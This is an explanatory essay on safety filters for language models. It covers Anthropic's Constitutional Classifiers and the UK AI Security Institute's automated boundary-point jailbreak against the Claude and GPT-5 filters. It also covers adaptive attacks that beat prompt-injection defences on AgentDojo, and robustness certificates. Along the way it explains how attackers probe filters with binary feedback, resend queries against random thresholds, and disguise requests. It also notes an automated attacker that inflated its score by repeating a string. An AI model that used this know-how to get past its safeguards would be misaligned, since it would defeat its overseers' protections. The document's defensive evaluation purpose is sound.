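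Explaining a refusal helps honest users more than attackers. Honest users need to know that a filter stopped their request, which policy it applied and where to complain. As described earlier, Anthropic usually names the policy area and adds a short explanation. With five policy areas, each query has six possible outcomes instead of two, so the most it can reveal rises from 1 bit to 2.6 bits. In practice an attacker learns much less, since someone asking about computer viruses can guess which policy the filter will cite. Highlighting the words that triggered the block would help attackers more, because it would show them exactly what to change.

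Appeals also reveal information, since a successful one shows that a text should have passed. But a human reviewer handles far fewer cases than an automated attack can send, and the defender can require an identifiable account for each appeal. Refusing appeals would do little to protect the filter and would leave honest users with no way to correct its mistakes.

### Varying the answers, the threshold or the policy

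Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested random wrong answers as a defence against attacks that copy linear rules. At Amazon's prices, the defence raised the cost of copying most of the rules from $0.09 to $3.65, which is 40 times as much but still trivial. They also prove that the defence must fail whenever the service is right more than half the time on every input, because the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer.

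A service could prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same input, but then some honest users would get a wrong answer every time they tried. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also examined a defence that varied its errors with the input. It held up better against learners who chose their queries, but a learner using random examples still broke it.

Varying the threshold can help the attacker. Suppose a filter blocks at 0.7 and a harmful request scores 0.75. With a fixed threshold, that request fails every time. If the service instead draws a new threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 for each request, the same text passes a quarter of the time, and someone who sends it ten times has a 94% chance of getting it through at least once. Keeping one random threshold for each account would make resending the request useless, unless the attacker had several accounts. But some honest users would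 be refused questions that their colleagues' accounts accepted.

Yao and colleagues recommend changing the policy over time, watching for suspicious queries, and withholding the answers to those queries or making them less precise. They tested none of these measures. Changing the policy would make some of what an attacker has learned out of date, unlike in the public test, where Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week. But a filter that protects against the same harms after the change has to make most of the same decisions, so an attacker's copy of the old filter would remain largely accurate.

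Frequent changes also create work for honest customers, whose software may suddenly stop working. An auditor's findings apply only to the version tested, so the company would have to number its versions, keep the old ones available and repeat the important tests after each change.

### Is a secret rule safer?

A password can withstand guessing because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. With a million possible passwords, an attacker needs about 500,000 guesses on average. Finding a threshold among a million possible positions takes only twenty queries, because each answer rules out half of the remaining positions. A password is like the narrow interval in Wang and Dughmi's example, which the learner can find only by trying one place after another.

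Unlike a password check, a useful filter has to treat similar texts in similar ways, or it would miss every harmful request that differed slightly from its training examples. This regularity lets an attacker use the filter's answer on one text to help predict its answers on similar ones. Keeping the filter's rule secret therefore protects it only until an attacker learns the rule. Once one person has made a good copy, they can share it with others, who can use it without having to probe the filter themselves.

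Keeping the filter's weights and scores secret still has some value, because it forces the attacker to send queries to the service. The company can charge for these queries, limit them and look for signs of probing. If it published the weights, the attacker could do all the testing offline and send only the finished input. The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether the company takes these measures.

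That argument does not apply to the policy, the written description of what the filter should block. A student who knows that the filter covers biological weapons can tell why it blocked a question about bacteria and explain the mistake in an appeal. An attacker with a harmful request about the same subject learns almost nothing new from the description. Auditors also need scores and enough queries to search for failures themselves. If only the company can test a secret filter thoroughly, outsiders have to trust its claim that the filter works, while a determined attacker may find the faults anyway.

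## A government test of two deployed filters

In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards, attacked the filters guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated search got past both filters using only binary feedback. Until then, Anthropic's filter had held up well against people who had spent thousands of hours trying to break it.

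### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. The chemistry version, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned such rules into training data in four steps:

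1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.

The filters also train on ordinary harmless requests, which came from contractors, not from customers' conversations. When a new danger comes up, the company can add a rule and generate fresh examples. Larger filters caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, and so did filters trained on more data. The method's weakness is that the training data contain only the kinds of disguise that the developers thought of or their models produced.

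The answer filter, which scores the text after every token, needs a special kind of training. The software can't take back a decision to stop, so what counts in practice is the highest score so far. If the scores after four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, and a filter with a threshold of 0.7 stops at the third token. Training on the maximum alone is unstable, since each answer then corrects only the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture:

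(1 − ω) · current score + ω · highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first prototype, and 183 of them actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400 hours. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single technique. A language model graded each answer against a rubric listing the details that an unguarded model had typically given, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

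None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Even these results probably overstate the harm, because the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. They either reworded the question until it was nearly harmless or drew out very long answers that happened to meet many of the grading criteria. However, the prototype resisted attacks partly because it was so strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

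Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different parts of the defence switched on. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, because many prompts had drifted far from the original question. Safety training lowered the rate slightly, to 14%. Adding the request filter brought it to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well brought it to 0.5%.

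The improved version that followed refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The increase was not statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Anthropic released this version to the public in February 2025, in the week-long demonstration described earlier. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and all four successes came in the last two days. Anthropic's count of 339 participants apparently includes only those who got past the first question, so many more may have tried and failed.

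The software developer Simon Willison objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks. He thought a technique that worked on some of the questions would already reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their stricter target with a simple model of a multi-step project. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a partial answer were useless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

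Willison's objection is stronger for a project with only three steps, where the chance would be 22%. The model also treats the steps as independent and leaves out other sources of help. Someone with a little training could fill a gap from a textbook, so a partial jailbreak might be enough.

### The second generation

Further testing by Anthropic found two weaknesses in the separate request and answer filters. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer. Both methods made the model less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the second attack left the model scoring little better than chance. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two attacks worrying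 because it suggested that someone could find a third that reduced accuracy less.

They responded with the exchange classifier and then with two designs that needed less compute. The table compares all four. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
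|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by guard model | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the last design had been no better than the first, 198,000 queries would have uncovered 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The results also can't distinguish the last design from the two guard models in sequence, and the attackers' rewards and questions changed during testing.

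The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the starting point. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to the new 0.05%. Measured from the first row of the table, the drop is about a third.

### How the probe learns

Like the answer filter, the probe must score a conversation at every token, but each training label applies to the whole conversation. Suppose two training conversations begin with the same explanation of how yeast works, then one continues with a bread recipe and the other with something the rules forbid. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, because one of the two conversations is labelled harmful, even though the opening itself is harmless.

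Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. If z is the probe's raw score, the weight of token t is

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

With three tokens scoring −2, −2 and 3, the third gets about 98.7% of the weight. An error on the opening adds almost nothing to the training loss, so the probe can score the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word can't trigger a block by itself.

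On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, which was almost as good as a separate guard model. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes, while two guard models made more similar ones. The combination may look slightly better than it is, since the researchers chose the mixing weights using the test data. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the guard model did. Because the exchanges were recordings, the attackers were not adapting to the probe.

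Anthropic gives a reason to expect adapting to be hard. An attacker can trick a model into producing a particular output, but has much less control over its internal activations. If the activations still represent the request well enough for the model to answer it, they probably also contain the evidence the probe detects. This is plausible, but a probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, and an attacker might be able to lower that sum without damaging the answer.

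### The institute's results

Davies and colleagues attacked the filters meant to prevent biological misuse. They sent requests through the companies' ordinary interfaces and recorded only whether the filter blocked them. As the previous section explained, these results are enough in principle to locate a decision boundary, but nobody had publicly reported an automated attack that did so against Anthropic's filters.

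After the search succeeded, the institute tested the resulting attack on questions it had not used in the search. It graded the answers with rubrics that checked for specific technical details. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used by the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
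| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with further elicitation | 68% | – |
| Best score with further elicitation | 80.4% | – |

Further elicitation here means basic follow-up, such as prompting the model again for a fuller answer. It made a large difference to the Claude results, so many of the answers that first got past the filter must have lacked detail that the attacker got only by asking again.

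The averages leave out every attempt that produced no answer, either because the filter blocked it or because the model refused. Davies and colleagues say including those attempts lowers the scores. For example, if half of all attempts had produced nothing, an average of 68% on the rest would be 34% overall. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, gives the averages without this qualification.

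The "best of 50" figures also need careful interpretation, because the institute used a rubric to pick the best answer, and a novice with fifty different answers would have no such guide.

The two tests also differed too much to show that GPT-5's filter was three times as weak as Claude's. Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system, while the institute wrote a separate set for GPT-5 to fit OpenAI's policies. The institute attacked OpenAI's input classifier, which checks the request, whereas the attack on Claude had to get both the question and the answer past the filter.

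In both cases the attack worked on a range of unseen questions, so it counts as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded with such limited feedback. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written jailbreak. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, claims a first only for the attack on Anthropic's filters.

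### What the attack required

The $330 bill works out at 50 cents per thousand queries, and the search used about twice as many queries as there were chats in the whole public demonstration. The price of the queries is no obstacle, but the $330 excludes all other expenses, and the institute had other advantages that an ordinary criminal would lack.

The test used accounts that were exempt from bans. This kind of search triggers the filter repeatedly, and Davies and colleagues expect that an ordinary account would soon have been closed. How reliably a company can detect such a search depends on how well it monitors activity across queries and accounts, which a filter that checks a single conversation cannot do.

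The search also dealt only with the filters. To stop the chat models from refusing, the institute added a simple jailbreak that a person had found. This is a smaller limitation than it seems, because people routinely find ways round models' own training, which is why the filters exist. Still, "fully automated" describes only the attack on the filter, not the whole process from question to answer.

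The greatest obstacle to carrying out the attack was probably the expertise it required. The institute spent months on research and development. According to AISI, a researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. An outsider would have to do the same work without that help.

The institute probably attacked a version of Claude's filter without the probe. It ran the attack in late November 2025, and Anthropic's month-long trial of the probe on Sonnet 4.5 traffic began on 1 December. Even then, the probe ran as a shadow deployment, which scored conversations without acting on the scores. The result shows that an automated search could beat a filter with an excellent record against human attackers, but it doesn't show how the newer design would have done.

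### Who the filter is meant to stop

The institute concludes that better filters alone won't be enough. In its view, the attack exploits general properties of machine-learned classifiers and can't be patched like a software bug. It recommends layered defences, including batch-level monitoring, so that protecting the model never depends on a single filter.

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to resist attackers less skilled than government specialists. Sharma and colleagues worry most about people without scientific training, whom a model could help to do what only experts can do now. Davies and colleagues acknowledge this aim in a footnote, which says that less skilled attackers may have fewer queries, less time and too little knowledge to build such an attack. The fact that government specialists broke the filter using protected accounts therefore does not show that it failed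 at its intended job.

The two positions are compatible as long as the people with the skill to attack the filter and the people who want to cause harm are different people. That might not be enough, because building the attack takes an expert, but using it may only take copying and pasting, since a universal jailbreak works on questions its inventor never saw. One expert who published or sold a working input would give it to the people the filter is meant to stop.

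Publication would also alert the company. Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks on social media and public forums since May 2025, when it also started a new invitation-only bounty programme for its filters. A jailbreak that circulates widely is therefore likely to stop working soon. A private sale is harder to notice, and the filter offers no protection against the buyer unless their questions trigger some other alarm. Building the attack takes a skilled researcher weeks, which is a serious barrier today but would matter less if someone released a tool that automated the work.

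### What the institute withheld

Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing, and both companies reproduced it with the institute. The paper leaves out the working inputs, the code and several parts of the method. The institute tested whether these omissions were enough by watching experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and found that the engineers would need substantial further research.

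The institute gives three reasons for publishing anything. Companies can't remove the weakness with a single fix, capable attackers are probably exploring similar ideas already, and defenders need to know to watch for patterns across queries. The first reason is the strongest. Researchers can wait for an ordinary software fault to be repaired and then publish everything, but if no complete repair is coming, waiting would mean never warning the many smaller companies that rely on the same kind of filter.

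Withholding details prevents outsiders from checking the scores or finding out which part of the method mattered. The confirmation by Anthropic and OpenAI partly makes up for this, because neither company had an interest in exaggerating an attack on its own product. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, also withholds its attack prompts, templates, code and detailed settings.

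### Probes, retraining and random choice

AISI reports that both companies have developed measures aimed at this attack but does not describe them. Anthropic shared three early findings from its own experiments, which appear in an appendix to the paper by Davies and colleagues. The findings are tentative and come without figures.

Filters based on probes may resist the attack better than guard models that process only text, possibly because suitable inputs are harder to find. This fits Anthropic's argument about internal activations and would favour the newer design. However, attackers may still find such inputs if they search for longer.

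**Retraining.** Training a filter on inputs that the attack has found may help it detect new ones. A company would need a supply of these inputs, which it could produce by attacking its own filter for a few hundred dollars a time. It would have to repeat the attack after every change to the filter. It would also have to check that the retrained filter hadn't begun to block unusual but harmless text, such as computer logs or badly scanned documents.

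Sending each request at random to one of two similarly trained classifiers may make the system more robust, even when the attack can beat either classifier alone. Like a random threshold, this does little against an attacker who already has an input that works some of the time, because they can resend it.

The benefit more likely comes earlier, during the search. A single classifier always gives the same input the same verdict, so one query is enough to test a change. If there are two, a pass may only mean that the request happened to reach the more lenient one. An input that fools just one of them will pass five times in a row about 3% of the time, so an attacker needs several repetitions to be fairly sure that it fools both, which multiplies the number of queries in the search. At the institute's prices, ten times as many queries against Claude would still cost only $3,300, but they would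 produce roughly ten times as many blocked requests for the company to notice.

A company could instead run both classifiers on every request and block it if either flags it. An input that got past only one would then always be blocked. But this would double the computation, block every harmless request that either classifier wrongly flags, and again give the attacker consistent answers to learn from. Random choice takes no more computation than running one classifier, and its false-alarm rate is an average of the two. However, a harmless question that only one classifier flags may be refused on one try and answered on the next.

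Either arrangement helps more when the two classifiers make different mistakes. "Similarly trained" classifiers probably make many of the same mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests that a probe and a guard model would make a better pair than two guard models. Davies and colleagues did not test their attack on filters with a strong random element, so the size of the effect is unknown.

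### Later tests

Anthropic's filters were still vulnerable in the spring of 2026. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) tested a range of jailbreaks on three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The test used 25 harmful biology prompts and scored each conversation with the latest filter then in use. For each model, the filter caught at most two of the 25 conversations that used the institute's method, so between 92% and 100% passed.

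In the same test, the method reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. No other jailbreak combined such a high pass rate with so little damage on all three models. Cunningham and colleagues had feared an attack of this kind when they saw how much earlier ones varied. The method almost eliminated an incidental protection against earlier attacks, which had left the attacker with a much less competent model.

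These figures do not show that the companies' countermeasures failed. The test scored finished conversations, so it could not detect the effect of a measure that acts during the search, such as closing an account after repeated blocks. It also evaluated the deployed filter as a whole, so it can't show whether a probe alone would have resisted better.

A broader test in July had more favourable results for newer models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a non-profit research group, describes a test in which researchers ran 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none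 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding the first one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The researchers spent more than $14,200 on the other two models without finding any.

FAR.AI's $14,200 and the institute's $330 come from different kinds of attack, so the gap doesn't mean that filters had become forty times as strong. FAR.AI combined known techniques, which a developer can train a filter on, while the institute's search built a new attack for each target and adjusted it to the filter's responses. FAR.AI itself calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". The result does show that the two companies with the strongest filters had blocked the cheap attacks, which is most of what is needed to defend against unskilled attackers.

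The institute has continued to break newer systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in 2026, reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Davies told the newspaper that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back, but he did not say which fixes held.

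Checking the fixes requires access to the new models, preferably before release. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would reportedly not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had already declined once that month. The institute can still attack a model after its release, as any customer can. But without the companies' cooperation, its accounts could presumably be banned like anyone else's, and others could already exploit any weakness it found.

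## Testing defences against attackers who adapt, and proving robustness instead

The institute's automated search succeeded where thousands of hours of manual attacks had mostly failed. A filter's good record against one kind of attacker is therefore weak evidence that it will stop another. The evidence for many published defences is even weaker, because their developers tested them only on a list of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, retested twelve defences with attacks that adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

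### Why a list of old attacks overstates robustness

Lists of published attacks contain inputs that worked on earlier models. Developers have usually seen these inputs, and many train their defences on them. A filter that blocks all 100 jailbreaks on a public list may therefore have learned to recognise little beyond those 100.

The model may also resist the old attacks without a defence. Nasr and colleagues ran many of their tests on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, team chat and travel plans while some of the text it reads contains injected instructions. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even with no defence in place, so a developer who added a useless filter and ran only that attack could have reported a perfect score. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

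Attackers who adapt usually get more attempts as well as more knowledge of the defence, so the two effects should be measured separately. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks chosen for their effect on the undefended model with attacks chosen for their effect on the defended one, using the same number of queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the risk that remained after the defence was 0.57 for the first kind and 0.87 for the second on Gemma 3, and 0.48 and 0.64 on Gemma 4. Using four times as many queries to choose the attack raised the risk by less than 0.04. Knowing the defence therefore mattered much more than extra queries on the two Gemma models, at least over this narrow range of query counts. On Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed below 0.05 for both kinds of attack.

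### Prompts, training and hidden checks

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- a program that calculates from the model's weights which changes would help
- a language model that learns to write attacks by trial and error
- a language model that keeps revising earlier attempts
- people competing for prizes

They tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to work, mostly using the benchmark from that defence's original paper, so the success rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences.

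Three of the defences only add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Against these two, the standard attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds a passage that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Two automated attacks beat it 96% and 98% of the time.

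Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Against one of them, MetaSecAlign, AgentDojo's standard attack had a reported success rate of 2%, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The automated attacks also beat the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in every case tested. Researchers had found years earlier that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks did not protect them against new ones. Training helped only when developers generated fresh attacks against the current version of the model throughout training, and then only against attacks of a similar kind.

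The last two non-filter defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The attackers got past this check and still made the model do a different task, with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions, the instruction behind them probably came from the text it was reading. The search beat MELON 76% of the time on a Llama model when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time once the attacker had the paper and the code.

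### The four filters

The remaining four defences are separate filters: Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor, and the open classifiers Protect AI and PIGuard. The table gives their results on AgentDojo with two models behind them. The last column is the share of users' own tasks that the agent completed.

| Filter | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
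|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median is based only on scenarios where it succeeded. Protect AI's figures leave out some scenarios that its design made impossible, so its 81% does not mean that the filter made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack.

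Prompt Guard made almost no difference to either model. PIGuard blocked the standard attack completely, lowered the adaptive success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 49%, and more than tripled the number of queries needed for a successful attack on Gemini. But with PIGuard, Gemini completed only about half as many of its users' tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that even this protection would remain if the filter were tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

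Many of the successful inputs looked like routine office messages. A filter that blocked them would also block a lot of ordinary workplace text, so lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

These attackers saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt as well as its verdict, an advantage most outsiders lack. The results therefore don't show how well the same search would work with only the verdict. The government test of Claude's and GPT-5's filters partly fills that gap, but its search needed hundreds of thousands of queries and faced much stronger filters.

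### What 500 people found

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for prompt injections on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's actions after each attempt, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search tried. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

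The comparison favours the human participants, because hundreds of them could try a scenario that the search attempted only once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires one skilled tester may therefore learn no more than it would from software, while a large and varied group finds much more.

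The contest also shows that a success rate per attempt can be misleading. With Prompt Guard switched on, the share of successful submissions rose for five of the six models, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make attacks easier. The contest rules may explain the increase, because they rewarded people for shortening a prompt that already worked. Anyone who had found one therefore had a reason to submit many versions of it.

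### Does it matter how much an attack costs?

An attack success rate does not show how hard the attacker had to work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, and the other refuses nine times and writes it on the tenth attempt. If attackers are allowed ten attempts, the success rate is 100% for both models. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited money and choose methods that repay the cost, so a defence that makes attacks expensive may be as valuable as one that makes them fail. Computer security has long used a similar measure of attackers' effort, called the work factor.

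Their own measure is the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs to succeed on half of the test requests. GCG, the attack that adds a computer-generated string, needed 20 trillion operations against a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 400 trillion against one with 7 billion. An attack that used ready-made disguises needed 8 trillion against the smaller model and 23 trillion against the larger one. An attacker could therefore avoid most of the extra computation on the larger model by using the disguises instead of GCG.

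Part of the twentyfold increase also comes from the larger model's size rather than its safety. It has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of GCG takes roughly 14 times as much computation. On a hosted service, the company runs the model and the attacker pays by the query.

Nasr and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection. They wanted to test whether the defences worked, not how much effort it took to break them. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is more than current technology can supply.

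Their results also make the objection less pressing for these filters. Even against PIGuard, half of the successful attacks on Gemini took no more than 46 queries, which an amateur could easily send. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, reusing it takes almost no effort.

Cost still matters to a company choosing between two imperfect filters, and a fair comparison requires equally strong attacks on each. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same fixed attack and excludes adaptive attackers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks equal numbers of queries, since queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may lead to detection. The attack must also be strong enough to reveal differences between the filters. On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack had a 0% success rate against all four filters in the table, while the adaptive search had success rates ranging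 from 49% to 81%.

### What a sound evaluation should report

A useful result should report the attacker's access, query budget and ability to adapt, as well as how much the filter disrupted honest users' tasks. For example, when PIGuard was tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker who saw the filter's scores and revised each attempt succeeded in 71% of scenarios within 800 queries, while the filter reduced the share of users' tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Reporting success at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 800 queries, would show how quickly an attack works and whether more effort eventually defeats the filter.

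A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so this figure can mislead when it is reported without the harm to honest users. *AgentSecBench* pairs each attack with a harmless version of the same task, which exposes filters that block harmless requests too. The pairs also show whether a filter reacts to the attack or to the subject of the request.

Somebody also has to check the attacks that score as successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand because, in one experiment, the automated attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times without really defeating the defence. A report on such a test should also describe the attackers' skill.

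Even a thorough evaluation shows only that particular attackers failed within a particular budget. A developer needs a proof to rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

### What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a filter gives the right verdict for every input in a stated region. Suppose a filter represents each text by two numbers, a and b, and blocks the text if 2a − b − 0.5 is above zero. A developer wants to prove that it blocks everything with a between 0.6 and 0.9 and b between 0.1 and 0.4. The score is lowest when a is as small as possible and b as large as possible:

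2 × 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3

The lowest score is above zero, so the filter blocks every point in the region. One calculation has covered infinitely many inputs.

If the developer extends the region to b = 0.8, the lowest score becomes 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1. The certificate fails, and the point (0.6, 0.8) is a counterexample. Only about 1.2% of the larger region lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so 50 random tests would miss the problem more than half the time, while an attacker who could calculate the lowest score would find it at once.

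A certificate covers only its stated region, so its value depends on whether that region contains the inputs an attacker would use. Such a region is easy to define for non-canonical tokenisations, because retokenisation guarantees that every tokenisation of a text gets the same verdict, although that verdict may be wrong.

Researchers working on images can certify that a classifier gives the same answer for every picture whose pixels differ from the original by less than a small amount. No similarly simple region contains all the ways of expressing one harmful request, because a paraphrase can change every word of a text and keep its meaning.

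### Drawing a box around harmful examples

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoided this difficulty by defining the region inside the filter. They trained three filters for toxic language, based on the models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each filter converts a text into a long list of numbers, then turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a score. They recorded the lists for 10,000 toxic examples, treated each list as a point in space, and drew a box around the points, rotated to fit as tightly as possible. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of examples.

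Checking a box works as in the two-number example. If the i-th number ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the lowest possible sum is

min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + min(w₂l₂, w₂u₂) + … + c

where c is a constant. The last step of the filter turns a larger sum into a higher score, so if this lowest sum is enough to trigger a block, every point in the box is. The calculation is exact and takes very little time even for a large model.

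None of the three filters passed with any arrangement of boxes, because every arrangement contained at least one point that the filter would allow. Yet in an ordinary test, the Llama filter had caught all 100 toxic examples and wrongly flagged only three of 100 harmless ones.

However, some of the 10,000 toxic examples used to build the boxes had received extremely low scores. The lowest for the Llama filter was 0.003, far below its threshold of 0.80. A box that encloses a missed example can't pass, so the single large boxes were certain to fail. Kezins and colleagues reasonably cite these examples as evidence that the holes are real. But the ordinary test had used too few examples, and running the filter on all 10,000 would have revealed the same misses without any proof.

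Kezins and colleagues also calculated a weaker guarantee. They modelled the toxic examples as one or more bell-shaped clouds of points and calculated what share of the clouds each filter would block. The table compares a standard threshold, which balances missed examples against false alarms, with a strict one, which is low enough to catch all 100 toxic examples in the ordinary test. The false-alarm figures follow from the accuracy they report for that test.

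| Filter | Share blocked, standard | False alarms per 100, standard | Share blocked, strict | False alarms per 100, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3 | 80% | 3 |
| BERT | 55% | 6 | 100% | 59 |

The BERT filter scored 100%, but it would be unusable because it flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. The percentages also depend on how well the clouds fit the data. The Llama filter caught every toxic example in the ordinary test but only 80% of its cloud, possibly because the researchers had to use a simplified shape for such a large model. Even an accurate figure of 90% would only describe random draws from the cloud, and an attacker would search for the 10% that the filter misses.

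### Closeness in the filter and closeness in meaning

A box inside the filter is useful only if the filter places texts with similar meanings close together. Kezins and colleagues tested this with 100 toxic and 100 harmless examples not used to draw the boxes. For the Llama filter, the single box contained only 23% of the new toxic examples. GPT-2's box contained 83% of them, but also many harmless ones. Closeness inside these filters therefore only roughly reflects similarity in meaning, and did so least well in the filter that performed best in ordinary tests. The bell-shaped clouds did better for Llama, covering up to 97% of the new toxic examples in one configuration.

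The proof also covers only the filter's last step, so it does not limit how far the earlier steps may move a text when somebody misspells or rephrases it. If the misspelling *splanet* moved a sentence out of a certified box, the certificate would no longer apply, even though a reader would still understand the sentence the same way.

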